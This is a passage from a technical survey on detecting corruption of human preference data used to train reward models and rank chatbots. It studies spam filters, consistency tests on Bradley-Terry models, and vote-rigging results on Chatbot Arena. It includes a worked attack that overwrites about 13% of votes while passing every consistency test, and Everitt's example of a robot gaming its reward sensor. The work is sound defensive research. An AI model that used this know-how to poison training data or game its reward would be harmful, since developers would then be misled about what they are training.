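
Annotators differ partly because they see different prompts. Assigning prompts at random reduces this source of difference but doesn't reduce differences in taste. Because ε counts accounts rather than people, one person with fifty accounts counts as fifty Byzantine workers.

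### Spam filters and dissenters

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters remove spammers or dissenters. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two still contained the answers of known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and 19 of them were labeled as spammers. In a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 207 people answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were labeled as spammers. The labels came from attention tests, other data and manual checks, so some may be wrong.

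Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators using three methods and removed the lowest-ranked. Cohen's kappa measures how much an annotator agrees with others beyond what chance would produce. CrowdTruth also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. MACE estimates how often each annotator gives the correct answer instead of spamming.

Labeling everyone as genuine would be correct for 85% of the people in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey. No method beat this baseline in the survey. Kappa and MACE beat it in DICES-350, but their accuracy peaked when they removed only 2–4% of annotators, although 15% were spammers. All the methods eventually moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators when they removed more than about 5% of annotators.

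The filters work best on spammers who answer erratically, but the real spammers rarely did. Most gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random, all three methods did well. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth did no better than flagging nobody, because such spammers agree with many other annotators.

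These annotators were spammers and were not known to be steering the result. An attacker who votes with the majority on most items and dissents on a few chosen pairs would probably rank above many sincere dissenters.

### A correct answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a model of the same name for removing spam without losing the minority's labels. MACE assumes that each item has one correct label, whereas NUTMEG assumes that each item has one correct label for each group of annotators. The analyst supplies the groups, for instance by age or gender. In the model, annotators either give their group's label or spam, and the model estimates how often each person spams.

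NUTMEG was tested on 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with 500 items and five labels per item. On some items the two groups held opposite opinions. As these items became more common, methods that assume a single truth got worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25% reduced NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by 4.22% on average. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

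Smaller minorities require many more labels per item. With 10% spam and opposite opinions on 20% of items, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy for a 30% minority using five labels per item. For a 10% minority, it would need more than 15. If five randomly chosen people label each item, about 59% of items get no label from a 10% minority. On real ratings, training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

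All the simulated spam was random, so the results provide little evidence about how NUTMEG handles coordinated lying. Suppose the 30% who put C first in the running example all belong to one recorded group. NUTMEG would treat their ranking as the group's correct answer and rate them as reliable, even if they were saboteurs who had lied about their age when they signed up. If the same 30% were sincere but spread evenly across the recorded groups, NUTMEG would rate them as spammers.

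### Filtering for consistency

A consistency filter does not penalise people for being in a minority, but it can still favour one side. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. For each annotator and theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings. They took a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

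The more consistent half of the annotators rated content as more harmful than the other half did, and the 13-point shift mentioned earlier is the gap between them. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To measure the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half flipped 11.

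The 18.6% of flipped labels mentioned earlier could be both counts combined, 28 flips in about 150 prompts. Filtering for consistency alone would then have flipped about 11%. The 18.6% could also be 17 flips in about 91 prompts.

Neither figure shows which half was right. An annotator who rates every mention of self-harm at 95 will look more consistent than one who judges each prompt on its details and so gives varied ratings within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. They also warn that consistency checks miss people who consistently interpret a word such as "helpful" in their own way.

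### Removing dissent or keeping it

Filtering makes most sense when a question has a right answer, as with the wrong dose. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* reports better alignment and robustness when training accounts for annotators' reliability. Where people differ in values, filtering can exclude some of their views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent demographic groups, and argues that even methods designed for diversity lose acceptable answers if they end by selecting a single target.

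Some models fix in advance how dissenting annotators are treated. One common model gives each annotator a number β and sets the log odds of their choice to β times the score difference. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF that people with a larger β follow the reward more closely. In the running example, if 30% of annotators reverse the majority's ranking and β may be negative, the fit gives them a negative β and counts each of their votes for C as evidence for A. This treatment suits saboteurs but misinterprets a sincere minority's votes. A single β per person does not answer the question Liu and colleagues raise of whether the target should be average utility, one group's utility, each person's own or some robust combination.

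| Annotator | Repeated questions | Agreement with others | NUTMEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | fails | ranks low | spammer |
| Sincere member of a firm minority | passes | ranks low | reliable if the minority is a recorded group |
| Saboteur who copies that minority | passes | ranks low | reliable if registered in the same group |
| Saboteur who dissents only on a few chosen pairs | passes | ranks high | probably reliable |

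Removing dissenters stops an attack only if honest annotators mostly agree with each other and outnumber the attackers, and the attackers dissent often enough to be removed. Keeping dissenters is safe only if the attackers are few, or if they act separately and their votes largely cancel out. Researchers cannot confirm either set of assumptions from votes and annotator identifiers alone, because attackers can copy the voting pattern of an honest minority. Distinguishing honest minorities from attackers requires outside information, such as questions with verified answers.

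Until an analyst has such information, the results of Fleisig and colleagues support removing only the lowest-ranked few percent when the aim is to preserve a range of opinion. If there are organised attackers, such a light filter would probably miss most of them, and the analyst would have to allow for the error they can cause.

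## Testing whether any reward fits the data

Bradley-Terry implies an exact relation among the choice shares, which an analyst can test before fitting any reward. The test needs only those shares, so it is simpler than filtering annotators, which requires a record of who cast each vote.

### Log odds around a cycle

According to Xing, when comparisons link a set of responses together, a Bradley-Terry reward reproduces the choice shares if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. A cycle is a chain of comparisons that returns to its starting point, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Reversing the order of a pair changes the sign of its log odds.

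If a reward exists, the log odds around the cycle are r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A, which sum to zero. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can construct a reward by setting C's score to zero and scoring every other response by the sum of the log odds along any route to C. All routes from a response give the same score because any two of them form a cycle.

In the running example the sum is

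0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847,

so no reward fits. In the medical example, where readers overlook a wrong dose unless nothing else differs, the sum is 1.10.

The criterion is useful only if the data contain cycles. When comparisons link all the responses, the number of independent cycles is the number of compared pairs minus the number of responses, plus one. A dataset with two responses per prompt has no cycles within any prompt, however many prompts it covers. Leaderboards are easier to test because they repeatedly compare the same few models.

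With finite data the sum is never exactly zero, so the analyst has to compare it with its standard error. An estimated log odds has a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)) after n comparisons, which is 4.76/n at a 70% share. The cycle sum adds three of these, giving 14.3/n. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true sum is 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

n ≈ 2.8² × 14.3 / 0.847² ≈ 156 comparisons per pair,

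or about 470 in total. The requirement grows with the inverse square of the sum, so a sum a quarter as large would need about 2,500 per pair. Xing's example of uneven attention, where every majority is right but the fit ranks B first, has a sum of 2 at the scale used earlier. About 35 comparisons per pair would reveal it.

### A reward-like part and a cyclic part

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, turn this yes-or-no criterion into a measurement. They split the pairwise preferences into a part that comes from a single set of scores and a part that only circulates. The first part is the least-squares projection described earlier, and the second is whatever it leaves over. With equal sampling, the running example splits like this:

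| Pair | Observed log odds | Reward-like part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| A over C | 0.847 | 1.130 | −0.282 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount, so it favours no response overall. It accounts for one ninth of the sum of squares.

Xing also calculates that, when choices are not too lopsided, the best reward's average loss per comparison exceeds the minimum by about one eighth of the mean squared cyclic part. For the running example, this approximation gives 0.0100, and the exact figure is 0.0085.

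Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part again, into inconsistencies within triangles of compared items and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is in triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the broad ranking may still hold. For example, diners might have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, but nearly all prefer truffles to any of them. They stress that even one person who judges by several criteria can produce cycles, so cycles are not necessarily error or noise.

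Removing the cyclic part of the data would remove only part of an attack's effect. If an attacker lowered the A–C share from 84.5% to 70%, two thirds of the squared change in log odds would go into the reward-like part and one third into the cyclic part, which is why such an attack also lowers A's fitted lead over B, as described earlier. Comparing more pairs among the same responses helps, because less of the change then goes into the reward. If an attacker distorts one pair, the fraction of the squared change that goes into the reward, averaged over which pair is distorted, is the number of responses minus one, divided by the number of pairs compared.

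### A test for many items

With dozens of items, there are too many cycles to test one at a time without raising false alarms. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) combine all the evidence into one statistic. Bradley-Terry-Luce is another name for the same model. Their analysis is minimax, meaning they judge a test by its worst case over the possible sets of choice probabilities.

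The statistic starts from a random walk over the items. At each step the walk picks another item at random and moves there with the probability that the new item beats the current one. Good items hold the walk longer. Let π_i be the long-run fraction of time at item i, and p_ij the probability that j beats i. Under Bradley-Terry, π_i is proportional to e raised to the item's score, so every pair satisfies

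(π_i + π_j) × p_ij = π_j.

In the running example, the walk spends 53.8% of its time at A, 28.5% at B and 17.6% at C. With these values, the two sides of the equation differ by 0.038 for every pair. The walk moves from A to C, C to B and B to A more often than in the reverse direction.

Makur and Singh estimate the sum of the squared differences. If j wins Z of its k comparisons with i, the statistic is

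T = sum over pairs, in both orders, of (π_i + π_j)² × Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2π_j(π_i + π_j) × Z/k + π_j²,

with π estimated from the same data. This is the square of the difference multiplied out, except that Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) replaces (Z/k)², which on average overestimates p². The test rejects Bradley-Terry when T exceeds a threshold of order 1/(nk), where n is now the number of items.

One way to measure distance from Bradley-Terry, up to a constant factor, is the root-mean-square gap between the true choice probabilities and the closest ones the model allows. When every pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest gap that any test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk), and there is a test that achieves this. Ignoring constants, 100 items with four comparisons per pair give a detectable gap of about 5 percentage points. Four comparisons estimate a single pair's choice probability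 only to within about 25 points, so nearly all of the precision comes from pooling pairs.

Pooling works well when misfit affects many pairs, but poorly for a targeted attack. Suppose there are 100 items and someone shifts the share for one pair by 30 points. The root-mean-square gap is then only about 0.4 points, and by the same rough formula the guarantee would require k to be about 550. An analyst who already suspected that pair could test it with far less data.

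The theory requires that choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, that the set of comparisons is well connected, and that no item has far more opponents than another. It cannot cover pairs that nobody compared, because any split of choices between the two items would be consistent with the data.

Even a small departure from the model can affect the ranking. Makur and Singh prove that with n items, a gap of order 1/√n is enough for the random walk and the Borda count to rank two items differently. For a fixed k, the smallest detectable gap is also of order 1/√n. In Xing's three-response example, maximum likelihood, which follows the Borda count, puts B ahead of A by 0.12, while the random walk puts A ahead by 0.01.

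### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group left had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which gives 43 independent cycles.

The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone produces some cycles, so Xing fitted Bradley-Terry, simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from the fitted model, and measured the cyclic share in each. The average share was 2.5%, and 95% of the simulations stayed below 3.5%. The share reached 4.2% in 0.8% of the simulations (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave p = 0.007.

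On this evidence, the misfit is real but small. After a rough correction for noise, the best-fitting reward has a loss of about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly a tenth of the loss in the running example. An error of about 2 percentage points in a typical pair's share would produce a loss of that size.

The result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value on the same pairs rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once sparsely compared pairs were included. Xing attributes this to dilution by uninformative votes, which is plausible. But a tie is also a sincere answer, and an analyst who thinks ties belong in the data has weaker grounds for rejecting Bradley-Terry. Changing the minimum number of votes per pair mattered less (p = 0.046 at 50 votes and 0.008 at 200).

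### What could have caused the excess

Pooling different kinds of prompt can by itself produce a nonzero cycle sum, even when each kind follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Suppose half the prompts ask for code, where A leads B by 3 and B ties with C, and half ask for essays, where A ties with B and B leads C by 3. In the pooled votes, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 95%, so the cycle sum is −1.05. Pooling people with different tastes can have the same effect. Xing proposes a different explanation, uneven attention, and says the Arena result is consistent with it but does not rule out others.

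Manipulated voting is another candidate. In simulations, small numbers of votes have had large effects on rankings:

- On the dataset that Xing used, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the top model by reversing three votes or deleting five. Changes large enough to clear the confidence intervals took about 13 times as many votes, on average across their datasets.
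- Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used the same votes and found that 10% of careless or adversarial ones could move models by up to five places.
- Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, started from about 1.7 million votes. Hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank, and 20,000 raised models by about ten places.
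- Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, worked with about 100,000 votes. Manipulating under 2% of the total gained two or three places, and about 10% gained up to 20.

Careful attackers are harder to detect. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tests whether a user's votes match those of ordinary users. The test catches attackers who vote at random when their target model is absent, but misses those who follow the public ranking instead. Adding random noise to the published ranking lets the test catch these attackers too, but more noise makes the ranking less accurate. When Min and colleagues tried the test without noise on attackers who also cast some normal votes, it caught only 20%. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong expected winner. Even the strictest filter let the target model gain six or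 seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest. In the running example, the strictest filter would discard every vote for C over A, sincere or not, because the fit gives A a 76% chance of winning, above the 70% cut-off.

Zhao and colleagues explain that votes are hard to check afterwards because disagreement does not identify a bad vote. Four students with clear guidelines and unlimited time still agreed very little when rating answers to open-ended questions. Fleisig and colleagues add that manipulation is hard to detect when it is spread across many users. They also raised models by up to 15 places in the ranking by changing only the mix of prompts, which left no false votes to detect.

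None of this shows that anyone rigged the votes Xing analysed. Chatbot Arena's operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The simulations measure changes in rank, and a change in rank need not create cycles. Suppose planted votes for model T make up 10% of its comparisons. Honest voters choose T over a stronger model 30% of the time and over a weaker one 70% of the time. The planted votes raise these shares to 37% and 73%, which raises T's log odds by 0.32 and 0.15. A Bradley-Terry model can fit most of this increase by giving T a higher score, so the sum of the log odds around the cycle of three models differs from zero by only 0.17. Detecting that would take about 4,700 votes per pair, while the pairs in Xing's analysis averaged about 200.

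So the excess is weak evidence of this kind of rigging, just as its absence would have been weak evidence against it. An attack on a single pair should be easier to detect. On a pair with 200 votes, moving the share from 50% to 73% would shift every triangle containing that pair by about four standard errors. The largest deviation Xing found in any triangle was about three standard errors, which is unremarkable given the number of triangles. This is some evidence against a large attack on one pair, but the check doesn't cover pairs that aren't in any triangle.

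A stronger rejection would not identify the cause either. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the cycle sum in the running example is about 22 standard errors from zero, whether the dissenting 30% are answering sincerely or sabotaging the data.

### Corruption that passes the test

A dataset can also pass all of these tests after an attack. Xing points out that a bias with the form of a reward, such as a fixed bonus for a familiar format, leaves every cycle sum at zero but can still reverse the order of two responses. An attacker can create such a bias.

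Suppose honest annotators follow Bradley-Terry, with A's score 0.847 above B's and B's score 0.847 above C's. An attacker overwrites just enough votes to make B's score look higher by 1, which produces the shares below.

| Pair | Honest share | Share after the attack | Honest log odds | Log odds after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 46.2% | 0.847 | −0.153 |
| B over C | 70% | 86.4% | 0.847 | 1.847 |
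| A over C | 84.5% | 84.5% | 1.695 | 1.695 |

The cycle sum after the attack is −0.153 + 1.847 − 1.695, which is zero up to rounding. The cyclic part and the mixture index of fit are both zero, and Makur and Singh's test would reject no more often than on honest data. With τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on the honest votes would produce A 99.98% of the time, and one trained on the votes after the attack would produce B 82% of the time.

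This attack overwrites 13.4% of the dataset. An attacker who wanted only a tiny lead for B could keep every cycle sum at zero by overwriting slightly more than 11.5%. The smallest attack that ignores the test overwrites slightly more than 9.1%, all on the A–B pair, but its cycle sum is −1.14, which about 100 comparisons per pair would reveal. In this example, running the test forces an attacker to overwrite about a quarter more votes and to know the honest shares well enough to keep the changes consistent.

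## Extra data that can separate the two explanations

Other kinds of data can expose an attack that passes every test on the votes. Each kind rules out certain explanations of the votes if some assumption about how people produced the data holds. A capable attacker will try to break that assumption.

### Why some restriction is necessary

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that moves between states and sees a reward in each one. The reward it sees may differ from the true one because of a badly chosen score, a sensor fault or interference, all of which they count as corruption. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that if any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

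The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mirror world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r, and its corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the original world. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. This means its two regrets add up to the gap in true reward between the best policy and the worst, so one of them must be at least half of that gap.

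In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot may suspect that this reward is false, but it can't rule out that the reward for baking cakes is the false one.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states where an agent that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true reward still loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run. Here n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with ten such states the agent loses 0.9 per step, even though no reward exceeds 1.

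An agent can learn what a state is worth when several sources report on it. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives corrupt reports. If each state reports on both, and both report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, these values must be correct, because if either were wrong, both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent gets reports about each state only from that state, so the same values would let it rule out only the case where both are false.

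Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward if every state has either at least one observer known to be safe or more than 2q observers, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote is always right because the uncorrupted observers all agree and outnumber the corrupt ones.

A developer could imitate this by buying the same comparisons from three annotation firms. If at most one firm is corrupt and honest firms recruit similar people, the two that agree are right, apart from sampling error. The method fails if saboteurs make up 30% of the workforce at all three firms, because all three then report the same wrong shares. It also fails if the firms recruit in different countries and their annotators sincerely disagree.

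*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that similar states have similar true rewards and that corrupt rewards stand out from their neighbours. In two small grid worlds, an ordinary agent trained on the corrupt reward earned a true reward of 48. An agent that detected the corrupt states earned 64, the maximum, but needed about twice as much training as an agent given the true reward. These assumptions suit text poorly, since changing one digit of a dose can make a good answer dangerous. An attacker could also avoid detection by shifting the rewards of a whole group of neighbouring states together.

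### A small trusted set

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) analyses how a few verified records can help when the rest of a large dataset is unreliable. If only half the records are honest, the other half might be a shifted copy of them, and nothing in the data shows which half is which. The learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. In the paper's semi-verified model, the learner chooses from this list using a few records known to come from the honest distribution. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified records needed to grow only as the logarithm of the list's length.

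The verified records must come from the same distribution as the honest ones, so a developer should recruit ordinary annotators rather than experts to produce them. Suppose experts prefer the answer with the correct dose 98% of the time, and the collected votes prefer it 60% of the time. That 38-point gap could come from inattention or sabotage. If ordinary annotators working under supervision prefer the correct answer 75% of the time, the 15 points between them and the collected votes suggest corruption, and the remaining 23 points suggest honest error. This assumes that supervision keeps out saboteurs without making people more careful. If it makes them more careful, some of the 15 points also come from inattention.

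An attacker can get people into the trusted group, or tamper only with prompts that the trusted set doesn't cover. The developer can make the second tactic harder by locking the dataset before randomly choosing which pairs to verify. If an attack affects 1% of pairs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer would still need enough trusted votes on that pair to notice the difference.

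### Audit tasks with known answers

An audit task is one whose correct answer the developer already knows. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study how to use such tasks when annotators have an AI assistant that suggests answers. If the assistant is good, an annotator who accepts every suggestion is nearly always right, so paying for accuracy gives little reason to check. Yin, Su and Li prove that any payment based only on accuracy, including payment for random spot checks, must grow without limit as the assistant improves to keep annotators making an effort.

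Suppose an annotator who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the assistant's errors, and the effort costs the annotator e²/2. If the assistant errs with probability p and the annotator earns R for each correct answer, the annotator's best choice is e = pR. To sustain an effort of one half, the developer must pay 50 per correct answer when the assistant errs 1% of the time, and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time.

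Yin and colleagues instead deliberately make the assistant's suggestion wrong on a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinels, and pay the annotator a bonus b for each one corrected. The annotator's best effort level is then e = ρb, however good the assistant is. With sentinels on 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is again one half, and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per task. The experiments use effort calculated from these formulas, so they don't test how paid annotators would respond.

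Sentinels make carelessness, including letting an AI do the work, a less likely explanation for bad votes. This relies on annotators wanting the bonus and being unable to recognise the sentinels. Yin and colleagues argue that recognising a sentinel generally requires checking the suggestion, especially if the sentinels reuse real past mistakes, and that this checking is the work the developer is paying for.

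A saboteur can do that checking, collect the bonuses and still vote dishonestly on questions where no answer is provably right. Audits therefore cannot separate saboteurs from a sincere minority on questions of taste.

### Random assignment of annotators to pairs

If annotators choose their own tasks, different people may judge different pairs. The 70% shares in the running example could arise if experts judged A–B and B–C while beginners judged A–C, even if each group followed Bradley-Terry exactly. Assigning pairs to annotators at random rules out this explanation.

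It also limits attackers who control accounts but cannot edit the database. Their accounts make up roughly the same share of voters on every pair, as in the formula for injected data, so they cannot concentrate their votes on the pair that matters most. In the running example, injected votes would have to make up about 11.6% of the dataset to explain all of the misfit, up from 5.7% when they are all on A–C.

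Attackers can get around random assignment by skipping pairs until the one they want appears. The developer can record and limit skips, though honest people also skip pairs they find hard.

### Repeated labels and a button for no preference

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for an even split between two responses: every annotator may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or the interface may be forcing a choice on annotators who have no preference. Anonymous votes are the same in all three cases.

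Asking the same people twice reveals how much of the disagreement is persistent. Code a vote for one response as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, and let τ be the variance between annotators' average answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2.

When A gets 70% of the votes against B, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 42% of the time. If individual annotators also contradict themselves 42% of the time when asked to compare the same pair again, τ is zero and all the disagreement is momentary. If they never contradict themselves, τ is 0.84 and all the disagreement is persistent.

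Letting annotators decline to choose shows how many have no preference. A 70% share for A could come from 40% of annotators preferring A and the other 60% having no preference and splitting evenly. A similar split on all three pairs in the running example would produce the same 70% shares with no attack and no group that prefers C.

The formula assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will seem to hold firmer views than they do. Like the consistency checks described earlier, the formula cannot distinguish a saboteur with a fixed plan from a sincere dissenter. Saboteurs who want to pass for inconsistent voters must sometimes vote honestly, which weakens their attack.

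### Why three options reveal types that two options hide

Repeated labels require a record of who answered, but researchers can also learn about types of annotator from anonymous answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that one choice per person can be enough if each person chooses from three responses instead of two.

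Comparisons between two options can fail to reveal disagreement because σ is symmetric. Suppose half the population has some reward and the other half has its opposite. If the first half chooses A over B with probability σ(d), the second half does so with probability σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). The average is 50% on every pair, whatever d is. More voters would not help, because a population evenly split between strong opposing preferences gives the same shares as an indifferent one.

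Suppose everyone now names their favourite of three responses. Half the population scores A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2. If the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its score, the first half chooses A 87% of the time, B 12% and C 2%. The second half's figures are the same with A and C swapped. Together they choose A 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%, whereas an indifferent population would choose each a third of the time. B's low share is therefore evidence of opposing types, because neither type scores B highest.

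Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general result that choices from three or more options determine the whole distribution of types if several conditions hold. Each person's reward must be linear in known features, and choices must follow the exponential rule above. The features of the responses must vary enough. They must also be unrelated to the types of the people who see the responses, which random assignment helps ensure. The distribution of types must not have extremely heavy tails. Many varied two-way comparisons from each person would also work, but their number must grow with the number of features.

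The practical gain in their test was modest. They simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user, and trained a separate model for each type they inferred. When users chose among three options, the best model for each of the opposite types predicted that type's preferences 58% of the time. When users chose between two, the figures were 52% and 55%. Models trained with knowledge of each user's type reached 76% and 77%.

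*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that a single policy for a mixed population should use the average reward across annotator types, and that this requires more information about the annotators than the usual comparisons provide. But an organised group of attackers also counts as a type, and the method recovers that type without showing whether its preferences are sincere.

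### Response times

Xing proposes using response times to tell whether a nearly even vote reflects a small difference in value or a large one that people overlooked. Xing tests the idea on an existing dataset of 31,854 choices by 25 participants, who saw two tilted bars in each trial and picked the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference between the options was known.

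A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap between them. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, so gaining one bit about it from response times takes at least 29 trials. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

Judging angles is a perceptual task and may be a poor guide to how people compare long answers. The differences between angles were also visible to anyone who looked. A reader who misses a wrong dose in one of two answers sees them as equally good, and may take as long over them as over a real tie. The experiment supports the claim that response times carry information labels lack, but it doesn't show that they would reveal the hidden errors that matter most here.

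Response times could expose scripts and people who click too fast to have read the answers. An attacker can defeat this check by waiting before responding, and a saboteur who reads both answers and then picks the worse one may already have normal response times.

### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also change how people choose and see whether the misfit shrinks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, collecting rewards. People compared two short stretches of driving. In one model of their choices, people compare the total reward collected. In another, they compare regret, meaning how far the driving fell short of the best possible decisions.

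The researchers tried three interventions, each aimed at one model or the other:

- Showing people the relevant total or regret while they chose made their choices fit the intended model better. This experiment had 124 participants, including a control group.
- Teaching people to calculate the quantity themselves also worked for both models, with ten people in each group. The rewards learned from the choices led to good driving more often after training on regret, but did comparatively poorly after training on total reward.
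- Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models and settings.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people in one game and tested them in another, training on total reward still had a significant effect, but training on regret did not. They suspect that learning regret, the harder rule, and then a new game tired people out. They also note that the total-reward and regret models differ mainly for sequences of decisions, while most language-model training compares single responses.

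Such training can reduce misfit but does not remove planted votes, which suggests a diagnostic that they did not test. A developer could randomly assign annotators to training or no training and compare the cycle sums. In the medical example, teaching everyone to check doses should bring the sum of 1.10 closer to zero if inattention caused it, but not if an attacker caused it by altering the stored votes.

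The diagnostic works only for misfit that training can remove. In the running example, two honest groups with opposite values would still disagree after training, so the cycle sum would remain even though nobody had tampered with the votes. Attackers who took the training could also start voting as taught, which would make their earlier votes look like honest mistakes.

### Two additions to the running example

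The analyst of the 70% votes could ask new annotators to pick their favourite of A, B and C, and separately collect pairwise votes from people known to be honest. The results would depend on which of the three histories described earlier is true.

| Possible history | Favourite of the three (A, B, C) | Trusted votes (A–B, B–C, A–C) |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest groups | 70%, 0%, 30% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
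| Sabotage | 70%, 0%, 30% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Replacement on every pair | 53%, 30%, 17% before tampering | 64%, 64%, 76% |

B is nobody's favourite in the first two histories, because everyone ranks A or C first, including saboteurs, who reverse the honest order. In the replacement history, honest people choose B about 30% of the time if they follow the exponential rule. If the attacker can also change 6% of these new answers, B still gets at least 24%. Eleven answers without B would then have at most a 5% chance, so they would leave two honest groups and sabotage as the remaining explanations. If B gets about a quarter of the answers or more, only replacement remains.

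Trusted votes can separate the remaining two histories, sabotage and two honest groups. Under sabotage, honest people are unanimous, so one trusted vote for B over A, C over B or C over A rules out sabotage. If there are two honest groups, ten trusted annotators who each judge one pair have a 2.8% chance of all following the majority order. About twenty extra answers are therefore enough to choose among the three histories. Separating two honest groups from replacement with trusted votes alone would take about 150 votes per pair, because the predicted shares differ by only 6 percentage points.

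These numbers are small because there are just three histories and they differ sharply. Suppose instead that 2% of annotators are saboteurs who always vote against A, and that 71.4% of honest votes favor A over B. The observed share for A is still 70%, but detecting the 1.4-point difference would take about 8,000 trusted votes on that pair alone.

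## Bounds on preferences when only the corrupted share is limited

An analyst without thousands of trusted votes may still be willing to assume that at most a fraction λ of the comparisons are corrupt. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty in R3M.) Horowitz and Manski (1995) work out what follows from that assumption alone in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, the published version of the 1992 paper described earlier. They hold the observed distribution of votes fixed and find every honest distribution that corruption of up to λ could have turned into it. For a single choice share, this identified set is an interval.

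### The interval for a choice share

Let Q be the share of stored votes that favour A over B. If a fraction λ of the votes are injected, and a share c of the injected votes favour A, the earlier formula for injected data gives an honest share of (Q − λc)/(1 − λ). Since c can be anything from 0 to 1, the honest share lies

between (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) and Q/(1 − λ).

If the attacker replaced votes instead, the analyst also doesn't know how the overwritten votes originally went. The honest share then lies

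between Q − λ and Q + λ.

Both intervals stop at 0 and 1.

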